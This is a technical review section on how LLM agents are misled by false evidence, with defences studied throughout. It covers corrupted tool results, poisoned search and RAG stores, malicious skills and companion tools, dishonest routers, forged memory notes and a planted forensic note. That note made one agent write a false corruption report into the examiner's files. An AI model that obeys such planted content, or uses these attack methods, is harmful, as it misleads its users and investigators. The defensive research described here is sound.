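*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports much more encouraging results. The experimenters took runs in which agents had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require several facts. They replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue and left later tool outputs unaltered. Across 3,175 altered runs on three models, 87.5% of the judged runs still ended with the correct answer. Recovery rates were 94–98% for GPT-4.1 and 71–78% for Llama-3.3-70B.

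Much of the difference from Yang and colleagues' results probably comes from what happened after the first false result. Their agents could search again, but the new results also supported the wrong answer, and a repeated calculation was wrong by the same factor. No tool call could therefore reveal the truth, whereas almost any further search could in the ICML study.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested both situations with one agent in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and scored its answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The agent scored 44.8 with honest search results and 9.5 when every search led to related but unhelpful pages. When only the first search was misleading, it scored 39.1, so honest later results recovered about five-sixths of the loss.

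This result comes from one small, older model, and another of their analyses partly conflicts with it. Corrupting only the first search result accounted for a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o withstood a single bad result much better, but its performance still collapsed when all the results were bad.

The two main studies also differ in ways unrelated to later calls. The ICML study used only questions that the agent had already answered correctly with its tools, and it measured how often the agent answered correctly, while Yang and colleagues measured how often agents adopted the false result. The studies also tested different models. Nobody has rerun Yang and colleagues' test with honest later calls, so how much each difference affects the results is unknown.

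A later tool call that returns the true value helps only if the agent makes the call and uses the result. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) corrupted at most one tool call in each of 31 mathematics problems. Repeating the call would have returned the true value, but accuracy still fell from 100% to 72% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 82% for Claude Sonnet 5. In one case from *RITE* (2026), a shopping agent fetched the correct value again, then overwrote it while reasoning.

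Agents also usually recovered without acknowledging that earlier evidence was wrong. In the ICML study, this happened in 54.8% of the judged runs, or 63% of those that ended correctly. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually did not notice false evidence that read fluently. Failing to acknowledge the error matters more in longer tasks, where a later step may still rely on the false result.

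### Worse than no tool at all

Zhang and colleagues mainly asked whether an agent with a misleading tool would do better with no evidence. They kept the prompt, the available actions and the number of steps the same, and varied only what the tool returned. In the HotpotQA and FEVER tests below, the misleading tool returned paragraphs from pages other than the one requested. In FEVER, the task is to judge whether a claim is true, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

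| Task and model | True results | No evidence | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B (accuracy) | 84.2% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| GSM8K with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B (accuracy) | 83.0% | 52.0% | 14.0% |

An agent that knew how far to trust its tool would never, on average, do worse with it than without it, because it could ignore the results. These agents did far worse. They may not have believed anything false, though, since irrelevant paragraphs might simply have kept them from producing an answer. The calculator test is better evidence of misplaced trust. Its whole-number results were only about 10% off, but the model was much less accurate with them than without them.

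Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that accepted a search result only if repeated queries gave consistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rule rejected nearly all the corrupted results but improved scores only a little, because the agent then had to rely on its own limited knowledge. The same rule lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores. A signature check that rejects a forged scan report would similarly protect an agent from the forgery but leave it without a report. The consistency rule would also fail against an adversary who returns the same false result each time.

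False results can override what a model sees in an image as well as what it remembers. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about images using tools such as object detectors and text readers. They asked the model, Qwen3-VL-30B, for its best answer immediately before and after each tool call. In 309 sampled cases, the model was right before the call and the tool output was wrong. The model's answer became wrong in 43 of these cases (13.9%). This is a rough estimate, because another model judged which outputs were wrong, and two rounds of judging disagreed on 35% of the cases.

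A controlled version produced a much larger effect. Liu and colleagues gave the model photographs that definitely contained a certain object, along with a made-up detector report. The model put the probability that the object was visible at 0.993 when the report listed it as present and 0.142 when the report listed it as absent. The false report may have done more harm than many ordinary tool errors because it contradicted the exact fact in question.

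### Prompts that ask for checks

The easiest defence is to tell the agent to be careful. Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. The table gives average adoption rates.

| Added instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the result with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| If the result conflicts with what you know, check it another way | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
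| Tell the user about conflicting evidence | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Asking for a comparison lowered adoption most in search and with the sub-agent, but it also made agents doubt true results. Their accuracy with unaltered search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Asking for a second check did not have this effect, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. Their test probably understates the benefit of a second check, because the second search also returned rewritten passages. The effect of a second check varied by model and tool. GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate fell from 60% to 31% with the code executor but rose slightly in search.

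A general warning about tools also did little for the image agent. When Liu and colleagues told it to distrust tool outputs that contradicted what it saw, the probability it assigned to the object being visible rose from 0.142 to only 0.461.

Compulsory checks worked much better than optional ones in Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi's test. When the software intercepted every answer and prompted the agent to review its work, both Claude models returned to 100% accuracy. When agents had the option of asking a fresh copy of the model to review a result, they did so in only 7 of 54 corrupted trials, and accuracy stayed near 80%. The perfect score overstates the benefit of compulsory review, because in 11 of its 55 trials the agent repeated the identical call and received the true value, and the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool.

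Warning agents about a specific tool result can help even when they already have general instructions to check outputs. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), all agents had instructions to inspect unexpected outputs. They completed 10.9% of tasks without warnings and 28.1% when a detector placed warnings inside suspicious tool results and listed substitutes to try.

### Reliability labels

Yang and colleagues also attached labels to the false search results and told agents to take the labels into account. Agents adopted 75.4% of results with no label, 74.9% of those labelled as high in reliability, 70.3% of those labelled as low, and 71.5% of those given a numerical reliability of 0.10. Naming the source as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X made little difference. Without the instruction, none of the labels had a detectable average effect.

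These changes are much smaller than they should be. An agent that took a reliability of 0.10 literally would treat the passage as probably false. Labels are also insecure, because an adversary who can write the search result can usually write its label. Trusted software could instead check where the result came from and attach the label itself, but it would be better to withhold a bad result than to pass it on with a warning that has little effect on the model.

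### Training and steering

Yang and colleagues trained three open-weight models in several ways, including on examples of agents resisting false results and by rewarding correct answers, but training did not reliably improve resistance. The best clear result came from training Qwen3-30B on pairs of responses to prefer the one that resisted, which cut its adoption rate in search from 83.1% to 78.4%, with a small loss of accuracy on true results. Training GPT-OSS-20B only on successful runs with true results raised its adoption rate by 12 points. The training sets contained a few hundred examples, so a developer with far more data might do better.

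The models' internal activity carried information about which results were false. A simple classifier that read this activity just after the first tool return could tell true numbers from false ones among those the model went on to accept. Its AUROC was at least 0.993 for three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the false numbers were wrong by a factor of up to 100 or had the wrong sign, so they may have been easier to detect than subtler errors.

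Yang and colleagues then tried steering, which means adding a pattern to a model's activity while it writes. The pattern was the average difference between the model's activity after false results and after true ones. Light steering reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with false results from 23% to 29%. Accuracy can rise less than adoption falls because an agent can stop repeating a false number and still give a different wrong one. At the strongest setting, adoption fell to 3%, but accuracy with true results also fell, from 100% to 10%. Light steering of Gemma-4-31B barely changed adoption and cut accuracy with false results from 17% to 7%.

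### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments alter the content of a result, so they test forgery or authentic but false evidence. Few test replay. Yang and colleagues' wrong answers included values that used to be true, but the rewritten passages presented them as current. A genuine old report would carry its real date. The experiments do not measure how often an agent would notice that the date was old, or that a recent report was about a different package.

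Omission has been studied slightly more. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) found that losing part of a tool's output was the hardest disturbance for agents to handle. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found that truncated or otherwise degraded data led to fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs. However, these were simulated faults, whereas an adversary would choose what to remove.

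The adoption rates also do not measure how often real attacks would succeed, because they count only cases in which the false content had already reached the agent. In the search test, the false content had also replaced the relevant honest passages, whereas an adversary who controls one web page out of five would have to compete with the other four.

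## Forged sources and forged tool results

To deceive an agent with false evidence, an adversary must first get that evidence to the agent. Anyone can publish a web page, but far fewer people can edit a company's internal documents, supply a tool that an agent will use, or run a server that carries its traffic. The adversary's access also largely determines whether the evidence is forged or is authentic but false, and so whether checking its origin could detect the problem.

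| Adversary's access | What the agent sees | Why it looks authoritative | Kind of false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a web page | A search result with a real address | A search engine selected it | Authentic but false |
| Editing a shared document store | A passage from the organisation's own files | Readers assume that a colleague wrote or checked it | Forgery if it carries somebody else's name, otherwise authentic but false |
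| Supplying a tool | The output of a call that the agent requested | The tool's description promised this answer | Authentic but false, unless the tool imitates another or alters its results |
| Standing between tool and agent | A result under the real tool's name | It has the same form as a genuine result | Forgery |
| Owning a device that investigators seize | A file on the device | It is part of the case | An authentic file, which may contain a forged report |

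### A page on one's own website

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC reporter Thomas Germain described how his invented claim that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist ended up in both products' answers. He explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had received a tip that publishing an article on one's own website could be enough to change ChatGPT's answers to other users, or the AI summary at the top of their Google search results. According to the headline of his own article, the work took 20 minutes.

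Checking the page's origin would not have helped, because Germain did write it and publish it on his own site. The page was worthless as evidence because somebody who wants a reputation for eating hot dogs will publish the same claim whether or not it is true, so the claim's likelihood ratio is about 1. Few other pages can have covered the subject, so a search probably found little to contradict him.

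Germain's claim was harmless, but he reported that a growing number of people know the trick. A company could use it to praise its own products.

### Poisoned document collections

Many organisations use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step picks the passages from a document collection that best match the user's question, and a language model answers from them. PoisonedRAG, an attack published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, plants text designed to match a chosen question well enough for the search step to pick it, and then to make the model give a wrong answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* that attacks of this kind often need several planted documents, a pattern that an agent can detect when it compares sources.

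The adversary also needs write access to the collection. An employee may already have it. A malicious tool can also provide it, because the tool runs with the agent's own access to files and can insert false records into the agent's memory or document store. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes this attack in its list of 13 harmful tool behaviours. A single false record can mislead every later user whose question retrieves it. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of a store shared between forensic investigations, where one false entry could affect cases unrelated to the person who planted it.

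Suppose an intruder adds a paragraph to a payment policy that the finance department approved. A signature on the approved version would expose the forgery. If someone in the department with the authority to approve policies writes the same paragraph, the signature will be valid even though the policy is wrong.

### Attacks that adapt to search agents

Wang and colleagues tested an attacker that learns from its failures. They built a closed search system containing 197 million web pages and gave five models tools to search it and open pages. The models answered 100 questions from each of three sets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue), whose questions require combining several facts. For each question, a language model with access to the right answer wrote a short fake page supporting a wrong one. The experimenters' software then added the page to the search results.

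The attacker kept a pool of up to ten written strategies for producing these pages. In each of three rounds, a language model compared successful fakes with failed ones and proposed revised strategies. A revision entered the pool if it beat the strategy it came from or worked on a different kind of question. The experimenters also adapted the defence by adding descriptions of the attacker's known strategies to the agents' instructions.

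A judge model then labelled each run by whether the agent relied on the fake page, refused to answer because the fake contradicted real pages, or did neither. Two people and two other models relabelled 100 runs, and each agreed with the judge on 96 or 97 of them.

The table compares the first round of the adaptive attack with two fixed attacks. FactSwap replaces a key name or value in a genuine document, while AuthChain writes text tailored to the question. The figures are averages over the five models and three question sets.

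| Attack | Relied on the fake | Refused to answer | Relied on the fake, after defence update | Refused to answer, after defence update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactSwap | 9% | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| AuthChain | 51% | 5% | 24% | 14% |
| Adaptive attack | 27% | 48% | 17% | 44% |

Wang and colleagues count both reliance and refusal as success. The adaptive attack succeeded in 64.2–74.6% of cases before each round's defence update and 60.5–64.9% after it, but most of these successes were refusals. An adversary who wanted the agent to believe something false would have done better with AuthChain, at least against these agents.

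The refusal rate is high partly because the agents were instructed to refuse whenever documents clearly contradicted each other. They were not allowed to judge which document was more credible or to use their own knowledge. An agent free to weigh its sources would presumably refuse less often, but it might pick the wrong source. Its own knowledge would not always help, since Qwen3-Max without search answered 74% of the HotpotQA questions correctly but only 25% of those from MuSiQue.

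Warning the agents about known strategies helped some models much more than others. On HotpotQA, GLM-5.1 relied on the fake or refused to answer in 69% of first-round cases before the warning and 16% after it. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the total stayed at 89%, because its reliance on fakes fell from 24% to 7% but its refusals rose from 65% to 82%. That is still an improvement if a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer.

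Adaptation contributed less to the attack's effect than the starting strategies did. Wang and colleagues compared the full method with a version that never revised its starting strategies, using four combinations of model and question set. The unrevised strategies cut accuracy from 70–92% to 22–38%. One round of revision lowered it by a further 3 to 10 points, though with 100 questions per test, the smaller differences could be chance. In six tests against a defence that stayed the same, accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points between the first round and the third.

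### Right answers from fake evidence

Some of the successful attacks in these figures produced correct answers. Suppose an agent must say whether two people were born in the same year, and they were. If the agent answers "yes" because of a fake page with that information, the judge records a successful attack. The accuracy figures exclude such answers because they rely on the fake page.

This is a sensible way to measure an agent's reasoning, because the same agent would have been wrong if the fake page had made a different claim. A test that checks only final answers would miss the problem. With this measure, though, the 27% of cases in which agents relied on a fake is an upper limit on how often the fake gave them a wrong answer.

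### Fake pages under real names

The model that wrote the fake pages in this experiment was told to give each one a credible address, such as one on Wikipedia or a news site. A fake page with a Wikipedia address is a forgery, which an agent on the real web could expose by fetching that address directly from Wikipedia. Someone who controls only their own website cannot produce such a page, so the experiment resembles an attack from inside the search service, or between it and the agent, more than one by someone publishing on the open web.

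The software also combined each fake page with the user's question before ranking it, which made it easier for the page to reach the top five results. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off. Real attacks on stronger agents might succeed less often, but each fake page took only about 2,700 tokens (word fragments) to produce, so an attacker could make many attempts.

AIM Intelligence, a security company, describes a simpler forgery in *Tool-Mediated Belief Injection*. It simulated a search tool that returned invented articles under the names of TechCrunch, Wired and MIT Technology Review, and Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, summarised them as fact. In another test, the model declined to discuss unverified criminal allegations about a public figure when it had no tools, but drafted an article presenting them as credible when its search results contained invented testimony and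 court documents. These are individual demonstrations, so they do not show how often such a forgery works.

### Malicious tools in public registries

Supplying a tool takes more effort than publishing a web page, but it lets the adversary control every result the tool returns. Public registries make it easier to supply tools, and many distribute "skills", packages of written instructions and helper scripts that users install for their agents.

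Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. They ran the suspicious ones in isolation, reviewed the results by hand and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about one in 630. One actor who impersonated known brands had produced more than half of these. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. *MalSkills* (2026) searched a larger collection from seven registries and confirmed 400 malicious skills, some of them from registries that already used security scanners.

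Very little of this is known to involve false evidence. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious skills found in public, 86.3% of which included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Most were conventional malware delivered as skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues sorted malicious behaviour into six categories, such as stealing passwords and running code from outside sources. None of the six specifically covers a tool that does its advertised job but returns a false answer.

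The surveys' tests would probably have missed a tool that deliberately returns false results. They checked for stolen credentials, unexpected network traffic, disguised code and attempts to gain extra permissions. A scanner that works normally but reports one particular package as "clean" need not do any of these. If it runs on its supplier's server, outsiders cannot inspect its code either. The surveys therefore provide almost no evidence of how common deliberately false tool results are.

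*Exposed by Design* (2026), a July audit of internet-facing MCP servers, recorded "tool poisoning" on 47 of the 414 servers it covered. The term usually refers to tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions for the model. A scanner's finding does not prove that the server's operator meant harm.

Malicious tools are hard to screen out before users install them. Hu and colleagues used language models to generate thousands of malicious tools, for roughly one to three cents each, and tested general malware scanners and scanners built for agent tools. The scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

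A signature would help against the brand impersonators if the user knows which key belongs to the real company, but it would not expose a malicious scanner that returns a false "clean" report under its own name.

### Tools that alter other tools' results

A malicious tool can also corrupt the results of a legitimate one. Agents choose tools by reading their descriptions. If the malicious tool is described as preparing the input for a popular tool, or checking its output, the agent may run the two together. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS 2026) calls this attack "cross-tool polluting".

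In one reported run, a user asked an agent for Netflix's share price. A malicious tool that ran before the stock tool changed the ticker symbol to Nike's, so the stock tool returned a genuine price for the wrong company. The price lacked context match (it did not correspond to the user's request), and comparing the stock tool's input with that request would have exposed the switch.

Another malicious tool ran after a financial data service, supposedly to check the format of the service's results. It increased the reported share price by 10% and passed the altered figure to the agent. If the agent reports this figure as coming from the data service, it has accepted a forgery. To detect the change, the agent has to compare the figure with the service's original output.

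Agents sometimes called these helper tools unnecessarily. For example, GPT-4o-mini could give the ticker symbols of public companies without a tool, but it still called a lookup tool for them.

Li and colleagues then automated the attack. For each of 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents, their program generated malicious companion tools to run before and after it. Agents used a companion alongside 50 of the tools, and the companions corrupted the input or output of 45 (68% of the 66). Several published defences did not stop the attack.

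The 68% is the share of tools for which at least one of five attempts succeeded, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Only half of those tools had two or more successful attempts. The experiment also started with the malicious tool already available to the agent. It ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so newer agents may choose their tools more carefully.

### Servers between the agent and the model

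Many agents reach their language model through a router, a service that provides access to several companies' models through one connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router decrypts everything the agent sends, then opens a separate encrypted connection to the model provider. The router's operator can therefore read every prompt, tool call and tool result, and the agent cannot tell whether it has received the provider's exact response or a substitute.

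A dishonest router could change "critical flaw" to "clean" after the agent's software has received the genuine scan report but before the model reads it. The agent's log would still contain the correct report. Checking a signature when the report arrives would not catch the change, because it happens later.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, examined 28 paid and 400 free routers. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one paid router and eight free ones, about 2% of the total, inserted malicious code into tool calls. The finding does not show that any of these routers also altered the results coming back from tools, although they had the access to do so.

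### False reports on seized devices

A criminal suspect may control a laptop for years before investigators examine it. In Breitinger and colleagues' rhinoceros demonstration, the planted note looked like the output of an automated picture classifier and included a version number.

The file was authentic because it came from the suspect's disk, which a hash of the disk image would confirm. But the report inside it was forged, since no classifier had produced it. Investigators could catch such forgeries by accepting classifier reports only from their own software, never from files on the device under examination.

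The model had received only text, so Breitinger and colleagues added a tool that supplied the images. With this tool, gemma-4-12b reported that the note contradicted the pictures. The tool stopped the attack on only one of the two models they tested it on.

The planted note also worked on gemma-4-26b and ministral-3-8B, but often the agent never found or opened it. The attacks succeeded less often against larger models. Limiting the agent's permissions did not prevent the false conclusion, because reading a file is enough to mislead an agent. The model's answer mentioned the note, which would have given a careful examiner a reason to look at the photographs. All of these models were small and ran locally, and nobody has repeated the tests on commercial forensic products.

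Those commercial products may be easier to attack in one respect, because every customer gets the same prompts and procedures. A suspect who obtained a copy could rehearse against it in private, much as the adaptive attacker did against the search agents.

In another demonstration, the planted note contained a false claim that the disk image had failed a check and an instruction to record the fault before reporting any findings. The agent found a writable folder on the examiner's computer and created a file there, falsely stating that the image was badly corrupted and its data unreliable. A later reader would find the file among the examiner's own working notes, with no obvious sign that the suspect had dictated it.

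## Forged records of completed steps

A false report can be more effective when planted among an agent's own notes than on a seized disk, because the agent reads the notes as a record of its own work and cannot remember whether it did that work. If a note records that the agent has already validated a data source, the agent can reasonably skip the validation, since it keeps notes partly to avoid repeating work.

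### An attack through the notes

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) describes an attack of this kind called FARMA. The attacker can add entries to the agent's stored notes, but cannot read them back, change the model or its instructions, or watch the agent work. An insider, another user of a shared store, or a compromised plugin with permission to write to memory would have this access.

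Outsiders try to write to agents' memories. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 prompts from 31 companies that tried to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted source, or something similar. The companies wanted the assistants to recommend them, and hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. None of Microsoft's published examples includes a claim that a safety check took place.

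FARMA's notes state that a required check is already complete, and later notes cite the earlier ones as a growing track record. None of them orders the agent to do anything. Repeating the claim should add little evidence, since all the notes came through one channel and their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/f, but models may not reason this way. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of memory poisoning, points out that several planted memories can make a malicious instruction look like an established requirement or precedent. Repetition also defeats filters that look for notes disagreeing with the majority, because the forged notes become the majority.

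Karamchandani and colleagues tested agents that import patient records, answer questions and shop online. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the careful action with an empty memory and the unsafe one with forged notes. In the patient-records task, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials on each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 52% of question-answering trials and 48% of shopping trials. In those two tasks the agent could also see retrieved passages or product listings, whereas the patient-records agent had only its notes.

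The agent had no way to tell the forged note from a genuine one with the same wording, and it should have skipped the step if the note was genuine. The 100% figure therefore doesn't really show poor judgment.

### Filters that look at wording

The same paper proposes a defence called SENTINEL, which screens notes before they enter the agent's memory. Its simpler layers search for suspicious keywords and check the note's stated source, although the attacker also fills in the source field. The most important layer, the Reasoning Guard, scores each note on features such as stock phrases and implausibly perfect track records.

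SENTINEL cut FARMA's success rate to 0% in the patient-records and shopping tasks and to 6% in question answering, and it rejected none of 326 genuine notes. When Karamchandani and colleagues removed the Reasoning Guard, FARMA's success rate in the patient-records task returned to 100%. However, they had compiled the guard's list of suspicious phrases from FARMA's templates, so these results mostly show that the guard detects text it was built to detect. In a preliminary test, it gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased the notes.

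A better list of phrases would not solve this, because a forged note and a genuine one can contain exactly the same words, and a filter that looks only at the words must accept both or reject both. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* found both kinds of error in a reproduction of the Reasoning Guard. Reworded forgeries succeeded about as often with the filter as without it. The filter also rejected genuine notes written in the style of an audit log, which prevented about a third of the agents' legitimate skips. The earlier result of no false alarms therefore depended on how the agents phrased their notes.

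Filters can also miss notes that do harm only in combination. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten model families on 1,227 cases of corrupted memory. Checks made when a note was written, such as consistency checks, stopped many attacks that relied on a single bad note, but did not reliably stop attacks that used several notes, each of which looked harmless alone.

### Checking the step instead of the note

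*Proof-of-Execution Memory* proposes ignoring the wording of the notes and keeping a separate ledger of the steps the agent has actually carried out, such as a required scan before installing a package.

1. The agent reads its notes and proposes either to scan the package or to skip the scan.
2. If it proposes a scan, trusted code outside the model runs the scanner and then adds an entry to the ledger. No other component can write to the ledger.
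3. If it proposes a skip, a conventional program verifies the ledger and looks for an entry with the same step and the same package.
4. If there is a matching entry, the program allows the skip. Otherwise it runs the scan, whatever the notes claim.

Each entry contains a tag that links it to the entry before:

mᵢ = HMACₖ(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁)

Here aᵢ is the action, xᵢ is its subject (the package), sᵢ is the step number and mᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's tag. The symbol ‖ joins the values. HMAC is a standard way to build a message authentication code from a hash function, and k is a secret key that only the trusted code holds.

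If an attacker changes an entry without the key, verification fails and the program does not let the agent skip any checks. Plain hashes would not reveal the change, since the attacker could recompute them. An attacker could cut entries off the end and leave a valid chain, but this does little harm here because a missing entry only makes the agent repeat a check.

The researchers attacked the ledger in three ways. They added an entry without the key, relied on a genuine entry for a different subject, and planted a note claiming that the subject was exempt from validation. The program blocked all three attacks. A simpler version, which checked only that the step had run at some point, failed against the first two. The full program also checks that the entry is for the right subject, and a replayed report lacks this kind of match with its context.

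Checking a ledger of 1,000 entries took about 1.5 milliseconds, or 0.12% of the time of one call to GPT-4o-mini. The time grows with the ledger's length because the program verifies the whole chain at each skip, although it could save its progress and verify only new entries.

### Six set-ups compared

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* compares the ledger with four other defences and an undefended agent. The three tasks resemble those of Karamchandani and colleagues. The steps at risk are validating a medical record's source, verifying a claim and confirming a purchase with the user. The table gives success rates for reworded forgeries, each based on 300 trials. The last column shows how often agents skipped a step that had actually been completed, as a range across the three models.

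| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Legitimate skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 99% | 44% | 99–100% |
| SENTINEL's Reasoning Guard | 99% | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
| Anomaly detection | 85% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signed memory | 99% | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
| Always repeat the step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Execution ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

The anomaly detector looked for notes that differed from the agent's ordinary ones. It failed because the familiarity scores of genuine notes (0.111 to 0.286) overlapped almost completely with those of reworded forgeries (0.100 to 0.294).

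Signed memory failed because the attacker controlled a plugin that had permission to write notes, so the system signed the forged notes like any others. A valid signature showed only that some authorised component had written the note. Giving each component its own key would expose a plugin that posed as the agent, but not an attacker who persuaded the agent to write the forged note.

Signatures stop attackers who have no key, but not authorised users. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) planted false company policies in an agent's memory, and 93–100% of these attacks succeeded without a defence. Signing cut this to 0% for attackers who could write to the database without a key, but the rate stayed at 93–100% for authorised users.

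Sharma's full design also includes a majority vote, which the comparison left out. The system retrieves 20 signed notes, answers the question five times, each time from a random set of five notes, and takes the majority verdict. A single planted note has a 5/20 chance of being in any one set, and it must be in at least three of the five sets to change the majority. The chance of this is 10.4%, and in Sharma's tests the attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials.

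This part would probably not have stopped FARMA. With three planted notes, the limit on the attacker's success rises from 10.4% to 68%. Karamchandani and colleagues planted at least thirteen. If all thirteen were among the 20 retrieved, more than 99% of the sets would contain at least one planted note. The vote also needs a judge model to label each answer as correct, malicious or neither, which is hard without already knowing the correct one.

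Always repeating the step is secure because no note can make the agent skip it, but the agent gains nothing from having done the work before. In the shopping task, the agent would ask the user to confirm the same purchase every time it resumed. Repetition still makes sense for a quick check that doesn't bother anyone, and it needs no ledger or key.

The ledger's 0% attack success rate follows almost directly from its design. An attack counted as successful only if the agent skipped a step that had not taken place, and the program overrides every such skip. The trials therefore mainly confirm that the software worked as intended. The finding that the ledger preserved legitimate skips is more informative, and it also held in a version built with LangChain, a widely used agent framework.

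### Whether stronger models are easier to fool

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* describes a "capability paradox" in which reworded forgeries fooled GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini about 98% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B only 44%. The proposed explanation is that the reworded notes only hint that the step is complete, and the weaker model often misses the hint. This is plausible because all three models fell for every forgery that stated outright that the step was complete.

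But the evidence for a general trend is thin. All three models date from 2024, and the difference is between one small Llama model and two OpenAI models, so it could reflect how the companies trained them. The two OpenAI models do not fit the pattern either. In a separate test, a language model wrote the forged notes and revised them after each failure. All of the notes fooled GPT-4o-mini, but only 77% fooled the stronger GPT-4o. In newer tests with false tool results, Yang and colleagues found that larger models were generally somewhat more resistant, though not with every tool. Nobody seems to have repeated the forged-notes test on the models of late 2026.

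### What the ledger does not cover

The ledger protects only the decisions that a designer has connected to it. For example, the program can block the installation of a package that has not been scanned. But if nobody has added a check on sending, an agent misled by a forged note can still send the package to a customer.

Its entries also do not expire unless the designer adds an age limit. Monday's scan would still justify skipping Thursday's, even if researchers had disclosed a flaw in between.

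A less obvious gap is that the entries have no field for the result. Suppose the scanner ran on Wednesday and found a critical flaw, but a forged note says the scan came back clean. The ledger would correctly show that the scan took place, and the agent would install the package. Signed receipts can close this gap because they cover a tool's output as well as the fact that it ran, and fuller logs can close it too. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a hash-chained log whose entries include what each action returned and whether a person approved it.

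The scheme also depends on keeping the key secret, because an attacker who obtained it could write a false history that passed every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues limit the damage by regularly publishing a hash of recent entries on a public blockchain, so that nobody can rewrite older entries undetected. This costs about $2.30 per 100,000 entries. An attacker with the key could still forge new entries, and the design does not guarantee that every action is logged.

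Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose extending such records beyond tool calls. The harness would also log what enters the agent's memory, what a summary drops and what one agent passes to another, and it would keep the log where the agent cannot edit it. In 240 test runs, half of them with planted faults, a log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults, while the full records revealed 98.3% with no false alarms. The records were designed to catch these kinds of faults, so they would probably catch a smaller share of other kinds. An attacker could still act through a channel that the harness does not log, or flood the harness with events.

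Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted agent service that keeps an append-only log of each session outside both the model's context and the environment where the agent's code runs. Anthropic built the log to recover from crashes and retrieve earlier context, but a harness could also check a log like this before letting an agent skip a step.

A log of this kind can establish whether the agent ran a scan, because the scan was the system's own action, but not whether a note about the outside world is true. Shah and Kathrotia can trace such a note to its source, but they leave open how to check whether it is true, except where a test exists. Tests often exist for code but rarely for web or office work.

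## Signatures and receipts on tool results

A receipt fills the gap left by the execution ledger. It is a signed record that a particular tool call took place with a particular input and output. Software can check the receipt even after the result has passed through relays, files and other agents.

### One signed report, from scanner to agent

Suppose the scanner signs Wednesday's report with its own private key.

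1. The scanner's software collects the values to sign: the scanner's name, the package's name and version, a hash of the package file, the verdict, the time and the identifier of the request. It can replace a long value, such as the full report, with its hash.
2. It writes these values in a canonical form, so that each set of values has only one possible spelling. JSON, the usual format for tool results, allows extra spaces and any order of fields, so two programs could otherwise write the same report as different text with different hashes.
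3. It computes a signature from this text and the private key, and attaches the signature to the report.
4. The agent's software rebuilds the same text from the report it received and checks the signature with the scanner's public key, which it must already have from a source it trusts.
5. It compares the signed values with its own request, to confirm that the report is recent and concerns the right package and the right file.

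Standard signature libraries perform the third and fourth steps. Developers have to write the fifth themselves, and a system without it is open to replay attacks.

The agent's software can check the signature to confirm that someone with the scanner's key signed these exact values. The verdict may still be wrong, and the scanner may have issued a different one since.

Conventional software outside the model has to check the signature, because an adversary can write "signature verified" into a forged report as easily as "clean". The software should also withhold any report that fails the check from the model, since models largely ignored reliability labels.

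### What an unsigned value allows

Each value in the first step blocks a particular substitution.

| Value missing from the signed text | What an adversary can do |
|---|---|
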